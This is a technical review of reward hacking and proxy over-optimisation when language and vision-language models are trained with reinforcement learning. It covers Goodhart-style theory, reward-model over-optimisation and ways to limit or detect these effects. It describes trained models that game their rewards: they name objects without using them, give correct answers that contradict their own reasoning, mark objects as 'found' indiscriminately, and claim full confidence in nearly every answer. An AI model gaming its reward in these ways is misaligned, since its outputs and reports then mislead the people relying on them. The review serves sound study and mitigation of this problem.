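- The reward-oracle gap is the average change in the judge's score, on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with the model before reinforcement learning. A negative gap means the responses got worse.
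- The worse rate is the share of responses whose score fell.

The table gives results for questions with clear risk labels. All columns except the score change are percentages.

| Model size | Hacking, outcome-only | Hacking, answer-aware | Hacking, answer-aware plus object words | Score change, answer-aware | Worse rate, answer-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 | +0.21 | 40.0 |
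| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 | +0.48 | 35.3 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 | +0.01 | 41.7 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 | +0.22 | 26.4 |

Under the outcome-only reward, the 2-billion-parameter model's average score fell by 0.98 points while its reward rose, which is over-optimisation. The 32-billion model hacked less often, but its average score still fell by 0.64, and 54.9% of its responses got worse. The answer-aware reward raised the average score at every size, although at least a quarter of responses got worse. Adding ambiguous questions increased hacking under both rewards. For the 2-billion model, the hacking rate rose to 48.1% under the outcome-only reward and 30.6% under the answer-aware one.

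Yao and colleagues also found that the newly rewarded failure rate exceeded the overall hacking rate in several runs, and concluded that training created new failures. The measure doesn't quite show this, because it doesn't account for whether the earlier response was also a failure. The drop in average score from the earlier model is stronger evidence.

Rewarding mentions of visible objects increased hacking by 2.2 to 3.4 points. All four differences were increases, though with 320 test questions each one alone could be due to chance. A model can earn this reward by naming objects without using them in its answer. On questions about charts, a reward based on a large model's judgment of whether the response fitted the image reduced hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual checks help only if they are reliable. However, the two rewards were tested on different tasks,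 and the same model supplied the training reward and judged the results, so the trained model may have learned to write responses that this model rates highly.

In another chart experiment, the reward depended only on the format of the response. Training multiplied the reward by 4.7 and accuracy by only 1.1, while the judge's average score fell. The reward ratio depends on where zero is set on the reward scale, so the two ratios aren't directly comparable.

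The choice of algorithm affected hacking rates in an extreme test that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and subtracted 1 for most other responses. The rates were 48–53% with GRPO and 67–68% with RLOO. Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's rescaling reduces the influence of very large rewards.

All these rates depend on the judge, which belongs to the same family as the models it judged. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's biases may affect the results and report no large-scale check against human ratings.

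### Correct answers that contradict the reasoning

A model can also reach the correct answer after reasoning that supports a different one. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with an accuracy reward on questions about images. In one example, the model's working gave −11 but its final answer was 10, which was correct and would have earned the full reward.

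Average accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6% over training, but the share of answers that were correct but inconsistent with their reasoning also rose, from 1.7% to 6.2%. If those answers are counted as wrong, accuracy started at 47.3%, reached about 51% early in training, and fell back to 47.4%. By the end, 19% of all answers, right or wrong, were inconsistent with their reasoning.

On multiple-choice questions, the model typically reasoned its way to one option and then gave the letter of another, or chose the option nearest to its result. An accuracy reward encourages this whenever the final choice is right more often than the reasoning. When the choice is right by luck, the reward also reinforces the faulty reasoning that preceded it.

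A language model judged the consistency of each response without seeing the image. It sometimes flagged consistent responses as inconsistent, especially when the options appeared only in the image and the response gave just a letter. Such errors affect the measured rate of inconsistency more than its trend, unless training also changed how the model writes its answers. The size of the effect also varies between models. Another model that Jia and colleagues trained on the same data ended with 8.2% of its answers inconsistent. The test checks only whether the reasoning agrees with the answer, so a consistent response can still describe something that isn't in the picture.

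Jia and colleagues reduced the problem by having a language model rank the correct attempts at each question by the quality of their reasoning. If one of four correct attempts is best, two tie and one is worst, their rewards change from 1 each to 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Wrong attempts still earn 0. Accuracy rose to 55.9%, and only 1.2% of answers were correct but inconsistent. Having the language model score each attempt separately, including wrong ones, also helped, but less. Accuracy was 53.8%, and 1.5% of answers were correct but inconsistent.

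### Captions scored by questions

Accuracy can also be the reward for describing an image. Fisch and colleagues' captioning system was rewarded when another model could answer questions from its captions. The reward depends only on what the questions cover, so a false statement about anything else doesn't lower it.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VCap*, describe the limited pool of questions as a weakness of such rewards. The calculation they use for their own method shows how large the gap can be. Suppose an image has $N$ facts that a caption could mention, the questions cover $m$ of them, and the caption gets $e$ facts wrong. If the errors fall at random, the chance that no question exposes any of them is

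$$\prod_{j=0}^{e-1} \frac{N-m-j}{N-j}$$

With 50 facts and 5 questions, a single error goes undetected 90% of the time, and three errors all go undetected 72% of the time. The reward also favors adding uncertain details, because a correct detail might answer a question and a false one will probably go undetected.

Scores for CapRL, a captioning model trained with a question-based reward, fit this account. When another model answered questions from captions, it averaged 66.6% accuracy with CapRL's captions and 64.7% with Qwen3-VL-8B's. But on a separate test of factual accuracy, CapRL scored 63.8 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.3. Lu and colleagues, who reported these scores, were promoting a rival method and don't present this as a controlled comparison, so differences between the underlying models could explain both results.

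One of their experiments isolates the effect better. Their full reward covers both completeness and correctness, and it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's factual score from 76.3 to 81.5. Without the correctness part, coverage still improved from 71.3 to 73.3, but the factual score barely changed, ending at 76.0. On another benchmark, removing the correctness part only reduced precision from 87.8 to 87.0. Rewarding completeness alone thus eliminated the gain in factual accuracy on one of the two benchmarks, but didn't make the captions much less factual than before training.

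### Confidence under a right-or-wrong reward

An accuracy reward favors guessing over admitting doubt, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the effect on calibration using text questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and asked the model to state its confidence in each answer. They then tried a reward that subtracts a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome $c$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

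$$r = c - (q - c)^2$$

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence matches the answer's probability of being right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.40. In general, stating the true probability $p$ earns $p^2$ on average. This rises with $p$, so the reward also favors the answer most likely to be right.

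The table shows the results on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions that weren't part of the training.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

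The right-or-wrong reward worsened calibration only on the other sets. On HotpotQA the calibration error fell, probably because more of the model's answers were right and not because it had become better at recognizing which answers were doubtful. The model seems to have claimed complete confidence in nearly every answer. A model that always does this has a calibration error equal to its error rate, and the trained model's error rates of 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other sets exactly match the calibration errors in the table. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

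Adding the Brier score almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10 and barely changed accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward itself. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even without such an analysis.

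Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it can't replace the Brier score here because its penalties have no limit. With log loss, an answer that has probability $p$ of being right and honestly states that confidence earns $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ on average, which is −0.19 when $p$ is 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, so the model does better by giving one whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. With the Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer also earns 0, but an honest answer with any chance of being right earns more on average.

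## When does optimising a proxy harm the target?

Likelihood and accuracy are both imperfect rewards, but a designer usually has nothing better to train on. Whether an imperfect reward does harm depends less on the average size of its errors than on the size of the largest ones and which outputs have them.

### Choosing the best of a hundred

Suppose a program generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Each score $S$ is the answer's target value $T$ plus an error $N$, where $T$ and $N$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, and the proxy's standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$, so the chosen answer has an expected proxy score of about 3.55. Its expected target value is half that, about 1.77, compared with 0 for a randomly chosen answer. With 10,000 answers, the expected proxy score rises to about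 5.45 and the expected target value to about 2.72.

The proxy becomes less informative as selection gets stricter. Its correlation with the target is 0.71 across all answers but only about 0.30 among the top 1%. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that with normally distributed errors this correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this pattern benign because the target still rises as selection gets stricter.

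If the error has a slightly thicker tail, the average target among the selected answers can stop rising as selection gets stricter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a target spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponentially distributed error. If the error averages 0.1, the average target levels off at 0.90, however strict the selection becomes.

### Rare, enormous errors

A variable is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Such a variable occasionally takes a value far larger than the rest.

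If target and error are both standard normal, an answer with a proxy score of 20 most likely has 10 points of each, because two moderately extreme values are far more probable than one very extreme value. If the error instead exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, an error above 20 occurs once in 8,000 answers, while a normal target value above 10 occurs less than once in $10^{23}$. The answer then almost certainly has an ordinary target value and an error of about 20.

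Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give exact conditions under which selection achieves nothing in the end. Target and error must be independent, the target must have a finite mean, and the tails must satisfy

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}\frac{P(N_1+N_2>x)}{P(N>x)}=2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{t^{p}\,P(T>t)}{P(N>t)}=0 \ \text{ for some } p>1$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are two independent errors. The first condition means that when the sum of two errors is very large, a single one of them is almost always responsible. The second means that the target's tail is sufficiently thinner than the error's. The average target among answers scoring above $t$ then returns to the average of all answers as $t$ grows.

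They also prove the opposite result for thin-tailed errors. If the target and the error $N$ are independent, the target has a finite mean and no upper limit, and $P(N>t+1)/P(N>t)$ tends to zero, then the average target rises without limit. Normal errors meet the last condition, but exponential errors don't, because their ratio is constant.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the error follows a power law and the target lies between 0 and 1, the average target first rises towards 1 as selection becomes stricter, then drops sharply back to 0.5, its value without selection. As a rough guide for this case, a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.99 with the target becomes counterproductive once selection is stricter than the top 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. If the target's tail is heavier than the error's, however, stricter selection makes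 the proxy more reliable.

A KL penalty gives no protection against heavy-tailed rewards. Suppose a reward exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, and training raises the share of outputs that score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The average reward rises by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of 0.013 from the original model. If training instead raises the share that score above a million to one in a million, the average reward rises by the same amount, with a KL divergence of only 0.00003. The model's other outputs are almost unchanged in both cases, so a target without a heavy tail hardly moves. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence, but they don't show that training would find them.

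### Errors that fall on bad outputs

Selecting on a proxy can push the average target value below where it started only if the proxy's errors depend on the target. If the errors are independent of the target, selection can at worst lose its gains.

The simplest case is again the normal one. Let the target have variance $a$, the error variance $b$, and the two a covariance $c$. Each extra point of proxy score then changes the expected target by

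$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, the slope is −0.25, so the target falls by a quarter of a point for every point the proxy gains. Because the slope is the same everywhere, this happens from the start of training, and comparing the two scores on a few hundred outputs beforehand would reveal it. Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign result excludes this case by requiring the target to vary more than the error, which keeps the slope positive.

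Kwa and colleagues describe a less obvious failure that involves no heavy tail. The proxy is the target plus an error, and the target is standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the target is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so the proxy is right on average at every level of the target. But only answers with targets in that range can have large errors, so they receive nearly all the highest scores. As the proxy score increases, the average target approaches 1, whereas it would rise without limit if the errors were independent of the target and had equally thin tails. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but answers with targets near 1 need smaller errors to reach a high score, so they predominate among the highest scorers.)

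When bad outputs tend to have large errors, the target can fall as far as its range allows. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the target is positive and averages 1, and the error tends to be large when the target is small. With one choice of settings, the average target among outputs with a proxy score above 100 is about 0.0001. Giving the error a thinner tail lowers that average to 0.000001, so tail thickness alone isn't a sufficient guide to the harm when errors depend on the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the target, but the average target still falls without limit because the worst outputs have the thickest error tails.

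They also simulate a recommender system whose users' tastes drift towards whatever it shows them. The proxy uses a slower rate of drift than the target does. Across 100,000 versions of the system, proxy and target scores have a correlation of 0.8. The highest target score is 56,539, but the version with the highest proxy score has a target score of 986.

Papers use different names for these outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when the correlation among top scorers reaches zero and strong when it turns negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it strong only when the target falls to its minimum. A case where selection returns the target to its average is therefore strong in the first paper and weak in the second.

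Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use these results to argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. They reason that nobody can write down what people want as a formula, so nobody can know the tail of the error in advance, and they consider the strong form a plausible default. Nobody can write such a formula, but not knowing the tail is no evidence that it is heavy, so it doesn't follow that the strong form is a plausible default. Developers also don't need a formula for the target to sample it, because people can judge a model's outputs during training.

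### The gold-standard experiment

Most later work builds on an experiment by Gao and colleagues that used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the one it scored higher. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Best-of-$n$ has a known KL divergence from the original model, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 3.6 for the best of 100. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas described the gold score:

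$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. In each formula, $a$ sets the early gain and $b$ sets how soon it turns into a loss. The gold score returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of its peak on the best-of-$n$ curve and at about 7.4 times on the reinforcement learning curve, where the decline is therefore more gradual. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

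Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had a similar effect to stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

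The gold model made the experiment affordable but limits what the results can show. It imitates human judgement imperfectly, so a fall in its score doesn't prove that people would have liked the later responses less. Its labels had none of the disagreement and carelessness found in human labels. The gold and proxy models also shared an architecture, so the proxy's mistakes in imitating the gold model may differ from those a model makes in imitating people.

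The fall in gold score is hard to explain with independent errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores mostly had thin tails, including for 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high rewards. Producing the highest-reward string 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. They conclude that Gao and colleagues' proxies probably overrated responses that were bad in other ways, though they can't rule out that those particular proxies had heavy-tailed errors.

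The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on preference data, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

### How much optimisation the data can support

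Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better gold scores, but they had no formula for the relationship. Aouad and colleagues supply one. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $M$ comparisons are available. For a model that may move a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point, the largest possible gain is roughly

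$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that could answer a given prompt. The square root of a logarithm appears because the largest of $n$ normal draws grows in about that way. With $pM$ at 1,000, the ceiling is 3.7 standard deviations. With a thousand times as much data it is 5.3, an increase of only 41%.

The formula also indicates how far to optimise. Stopping at a KL divergence well below $\ln(pM)$ leaves information in the data unused, and going well above it can't bring further gain. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula accounted for 97–99% of the variation.

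The ceiling alone implies that performance levels off, and whether it then falls depends on the proxy. The theory also assumes that comparisons provide no information about responses outside the dataset, whereas a real reward model generalises to new responses. The good fit suggests that this matters less than one might expect, at least for the models tested.

### Why proxy and target agree at first

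Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change of policy could raise the proxy while lowering the target. This test doesn't use probability distributions. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but lower on the target. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

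That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. Its proxy reward is 0.9 and its target reward is 1.9. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the target reward falls to 1. A small gain on the proxy can always be combined with a loss that the proxy doesn't measure. A language model's probabilities can change by tiny amounts, so almost every proxy for it is hackable. With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist, with one exception. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the earlier result by excluding the case where the policies' behaviours all lie along a single line.

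The definition covers every possible change of policy, including changes that no training run would produce. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and co-workers. The proxy must correlate with the target under a reference policy, and the proxy counts as hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse on the target than the reference policy.

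*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains why training on a proxy often improves the target first and harms it later. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction through it. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the target's, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the target. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can move only along it, and the direction that best raises the proxy there may lower the target.

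For example, a question might have three possible answers. A correct answer has a target value of 1 and a proxy score of 0.8, a plausible but poor answer has a target value of 0.3 and a proxy score of 1, and a nonsense answer has 0 for both. The policy starts by giving each answer equal probability, then moves in the direction that increases the proxy fastest.

| Stage | Correct | Plausible | Nonsense | Proxy | Target |
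|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Nonsense eliminated | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Both scores are lowest for nonsense, so both rise as training removes it. After that, the only choice left is between the two answers that the scores rank differently.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy first raises the target and then lowers it. They used small simulated environments such as grids and trees, with random rewards and proxies at varying distances from them. The target rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure includes even tiny falls and depends on the mix of environments and rewards. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and co-workers in which hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

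The geometry also leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the designer knows that the target's direction lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy's. Training is safe while the policy moves in a direction within $90° - \theta$ of the proxy's, and should stop once the angle exceeds that limit. In the example, the two rewards are 54 degrees apart, so the limit is 36 degrees. Once nonsense is gone, the policy's path lies 79 degrees from the proxy's direction, and the rule stops training when the target value is at its peak of 0.61. In other cases the rule may stop training too soon, because it guards against a fall in any target within $\theta$ of the proxy, even if the actual target would have kept improving.

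The rule also requires a reliable value for $\theta$. Commenting on the authors' blog post, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth objects that in typical real failures the proxy isn't even approximately right once behaviour becomes unfamiliar. When a government pays for dead snakes, the payment tracks the number of wild snakes killed until people start farming snakes. One of the authors accepts that two rewards can look close under current behaviour and be far apart by the paper's measure. Another commenter doubts that reinforcement learning on language models follows anything like the steepest route through this space.

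### The loss at a given KL penalty

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate exactly how much target reward a proxy costs when training reaches the best possible policy under a KL penalty $\beta$. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that training on the target itself would produce. Their result can be rearranged as

$$\text{loss} = -\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}\!\left(T,\ e^{N/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[e^{N/\beta}\right]}$$

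The loss is positive when bad outputs tend to have large positive errors. Lowering $\beta$ magnifies the largest errors exponentially, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss itself as growing exponentially. But it can't keep growing exponentially, because it can't exceed the range of the target. If the errors are independent of the target, the loss is zero at every $\beta$, although the policy moves further from its starting point to achieve the same result.

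Another example with three kinds of output shows the effect of $\beta$. At the start, 89.9% of outputs are wrong and have a proxy score of 0, 10% are correct and score 1, and 0.1% are wrong but score 2 by exploiting a flaw in the proxy. The target is the share of correct outputs.

| KL penalty $\beta$ | Correct, trained on the proxy | Exploits the flaw | Correct, trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
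| 1 | 23% | 0.6% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 3% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 62% | 18% | 76% |
| 0.2 | 39% | 58% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 99.96% |

The target rises and then collapses, even though no score exceeds 2. Bounding the reward therefore prevents the heavy-tailed failure but not this one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove a general bound on the loss for bounded rewards, but when rewards are at most 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, its worst-case constant is about 110,000, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

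These figures describe the best policy for each penalty, but training may not reach that policy. In tests on summarisation and safety, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that common training methods, including GRPO, achieved much less reward than the theoretical maximum for a given KL divergence. They didn't test the formula for the loss experimentally.

### Errors that don't matter, and errors that help

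Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study the route that training takes. In the simplest version of their model, policy gradient training changes an output's score inside the model, its logit, at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward. An output gains ground quickly only if it is already fairly common and scores above average.

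It follows that many errors are harmless. If a bad output wrongly receives −0.5 instead of −1 but the average reward is already 0, training still makes it rarer. An error on a very improbable output also has little effect, because that output rarely comes up in training. The output in the previous table that began at 0.1% could still take over completely because training ran for long enough. Shang and colleagues' guarantee covers a training run of fixed length, and the output has to be exponentially rarer for the guarantee to cover a longer run.

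Some errors in a proxy help training. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.20, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the mediocre output's logit grows at a rate of 0.284 and the best one's at 0.016. The policy shifts most of its probability to the mediocre output. Once the average reward reaches nearly 0.8, the best output has little advantage left and is very rare, so training stalls. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre output a reward of −1 avoids the delay, and training goes directly to the best output.

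By the same reasoning, giving a bad but common output a middling reward is harmful even if the best output still scores higher. The proofs assume a very simple policy, a single prompt and exact gradients, but a similar effect appeared in an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B. The model had to satisfy two constraints in each response. When one was much easier at the start, a reward of 0.5 per constraint could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while a reward given only for satisfying both led it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, either reward tended to work. In some exceptions, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

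Researchers can't yet use this classification to predict which proxy will work well. Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models against 13 reward models, and adjusted the usual measure of a reward model's accuracy to ignore harmless errors. The adjusted measure usually predicted the improvement in target reward better than the usual one, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

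### Applying the conditions to likelihood and accuracy

The likelihood of a reference answer can't produce rare, enormous rewards, because a probability is at most 1 and its logarithm at most 0. The maximum itself is also safe, unlike the maximum when a model is rewarded for the likelihood of its own text. A model maximises the reference-answer reward only by giving that answer a probability of 1, and it then produces the answer whether it decodes greedily or samples.

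Log-likelihood has a long tail only at low values, but that tail can strongly affect an average over many questions. Suppose training raises the correct answer's log-likelihood from −10 to −5 on a question the model still gets wrong, and cuts the correct answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.4 on twelve others. The average log-likelihood rises, even though the model may now get any of those twelve wrong too. A model that can't do well on every question at once may face such trade-offs.

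The independence assumption fails because likelihood and accuracy come from the same distribution over answers. Accuracy also has an upper limit. So neither the reassuring result for normal variables nor the theorems that establish unlimited gains apply.

Skalse and colleagues' definition and Karwowski and colleagues' geometry both require a fixed reward for each output. A model that scores its own reasoning doesn't meet this requirement if training also changes how it scores. One exception is the plain probability reward when only one wording is acceptable. Its average equals sampled accuracy for every policy, so the pair is unhackable. Log-likelihood and greedy accuracy can move in opposite directions, as models A and B showed.

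Frame selection with a frozen scorer fits the theory better, since every set of frames has a fixed likelihood and a fixed right-or-wrong result. In Shang and colleagues' terms, the outcome depends on how common the overrated sets are at the start, and in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' terms, on how much weight the KL-penalised optimum gives them. With a log-likelihood reward and $\beta$ at 0.2, the optimum multiplies each set's starting probability by the fifth power of the reference answer's probability. A set that leads to a wrong greedy answer has a reference probability of at most 0.5, so its multiplier is at most 0.031. A set with a reference probability of 0.9 has a multiplier of 0.59, about 19 times as large. Overrated sets can therefore end up with more weight than right ones only if they start out much more common, or if no set gives the right answer with much confidence. For example,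 a wrong set with a reference probability of 0.45 has a multiplier of 0.018, while a right one at 0.40 has a multiplier of 0.010. These limits on overrated sets may partly explain why likelihood training improved accuracy in frame selection.

A researcher could estimate the angle between the two rewards and the expected loss by scoring a sample of frame sets before training. None of the frame-selection studies reports either figure, or a curve of accuracy against KL divergence like Gao and colleagues'. Aouad and colleagues' limit doesn't apply directly to a likelihood reward, because it is expressed in terms of the number of preference comparisons, and a likelihood reward uses reference answers.

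No one has tested whether likelihood creates the kind of trap that Shang and colleagues describe. Suppose most reasoning gives the reference answer a probability of 0.01, a fairly common line of reasoning gives it 0.40, and a rare one gives it 0.99. Moving from 0.01 to 0.40 achieves 40% of the possible improvement in probability but 80% of the possible improvement in log probability, so a log-likelihood reward should be more likely to leave the model stuck on the 0.40 line of reasoning.

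An accuracy reward also overrates some outputs, because it rewards correct answers that a model guesses from the question without using the picture. Such guesses are common before training starts, so they are among the errors that training amplifies.

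## How can the gap be limited or detected during training?

A developer who trains on a single reward can limit the gap by capping the reward, as CALIF does, stopping training early, or adding a KL penalty, though a KL penalty can't contain every kind of error. Other methods add a second measure by alternating between likelihood and accuracy, mixing several rewards, or weighting each score by how often it is right. The developer has to detect any remaining gap with measurements other than the reward.

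### Likelihood first, then the task metric

Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, trained image models in two stages. They first trained each model to assign higher likelihood to human annotations. They then used REINFORCE to train it on its own sampled outputs, with a reward based on the task's metric. The order matters because in object detection, for example, an untrained model would almost never produce a list of bounding boxes good enough to earn a reward.

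On COCO, a standard collection of photographs, the second stage raised the share of labelled objects that the model found from 54.4% to 68.4%. Mean average precision, which also penalises false boxes, rose from 39.2% to 54.3%, although training the model to rate its boxes with a separate supervised loss probably contributed. A score for how similar captions were to human ones rose from 120.0 to 134.5.

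The likelihood-trained model could write good captions, but it didn't assign them the highest probabilities. Among more than a hundred captions sampled from it, some scored better than the tuned model's. Picking the most likely of 10,000 samples still gave much worse results than the tuned model.

The second stage depends on how well its metric captures the goal. Pinto and colleagues trained a model to colour black-and-white photographs by rewarding vivid pixels and a variety of hues, without comparing the result with the true colours. The share of vivid pixels rose from 46% to 97%, as intended, but the reward would also increase if the model coloured a grey wall orange.

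Several newer systems train in the same order. The one in *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) had supervised training on 22 million samples, followed by GRPO with rewards based on geometry. In *Falcon Perception-HD*, Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to a likelihood-trained model that outlines every object matching a description. The reward subtracts 1 for each missed object and 0.3 for each false detection. As a control, they gave the model one more pass of likelihood training on the same new data. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real objects detected.

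| Training on the new data | F1, crowded scenes | F1, average of six test sets | Outlines per crowded image | Duplicates before clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 56.7 | 182 | 35.1% |
| Likelihood | 77.3 | 57.4 | 248 | 46.4% |
| GRPO | 80.5 | 59.4 | 156 | 3.2% |
| Likelihood, then GRPO | 80.9 | 58.8 | 165 | 5.1% |

In crowded scenes, additional likelihood training achieved over half of GRPO's gain. However, it made duplicates more common, while GRPO almost eliminated them. GRPO's benefit grew with the number of objects, from 1.5 points in images with at most two to 21.5 points in images with more than 300.

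In one version of this training, F1 concealed a failure. The model outputs whether the object is present before outlining anything, and the reinforcement learning used only images where it was. Average F1 on a second benchmark rose from 67.0 to 73.3, but the correlation between the model's presence output and the truth fell from 0.60 to 0.39, because the model had learned to output "found" indiscriminately. When Chaybouti and colleagues excluded that output from the policy gradient, the correlation recovered to 0.62 but F1 reached only 68.7, so a developer choosing by F1 alone would have picked the version that was worse at detecting whether the object was present.

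The sequence has helped less with visual question answering. In *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on multiple-choice questions about medical images. Accuracy on 2,000 new questions was 51.7% at the start, 52.8% after likelihood training and 52.6% after GRPO with an accuracy reward. About 70% of the groups contained attempts with different rewards, so sparse rewards don't explain the result. The GRPO run was short, and validation selected a checkpoint after only 500 questions. A single-letter answer also leaves less for the second stage to correct than a list of 300 objects, which can contain duplicates or end too soon.

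### Mixing several rewards

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train a separate copy of a model on each reward and then average the copies' weights:

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_1 + \lambda\,\theta_2$$

If a weight is 0.2 in one copy and 0.6 in the other, an equal mix sets it to 0.4. The developer can choose the mixing proportion $\lambda$ after training by testing different mixtures on held-out examples, whereas mixing the rewards would require a new training run for each balance. Averaging works only if the copies start from the same pretrained model and stay fairly close to it.

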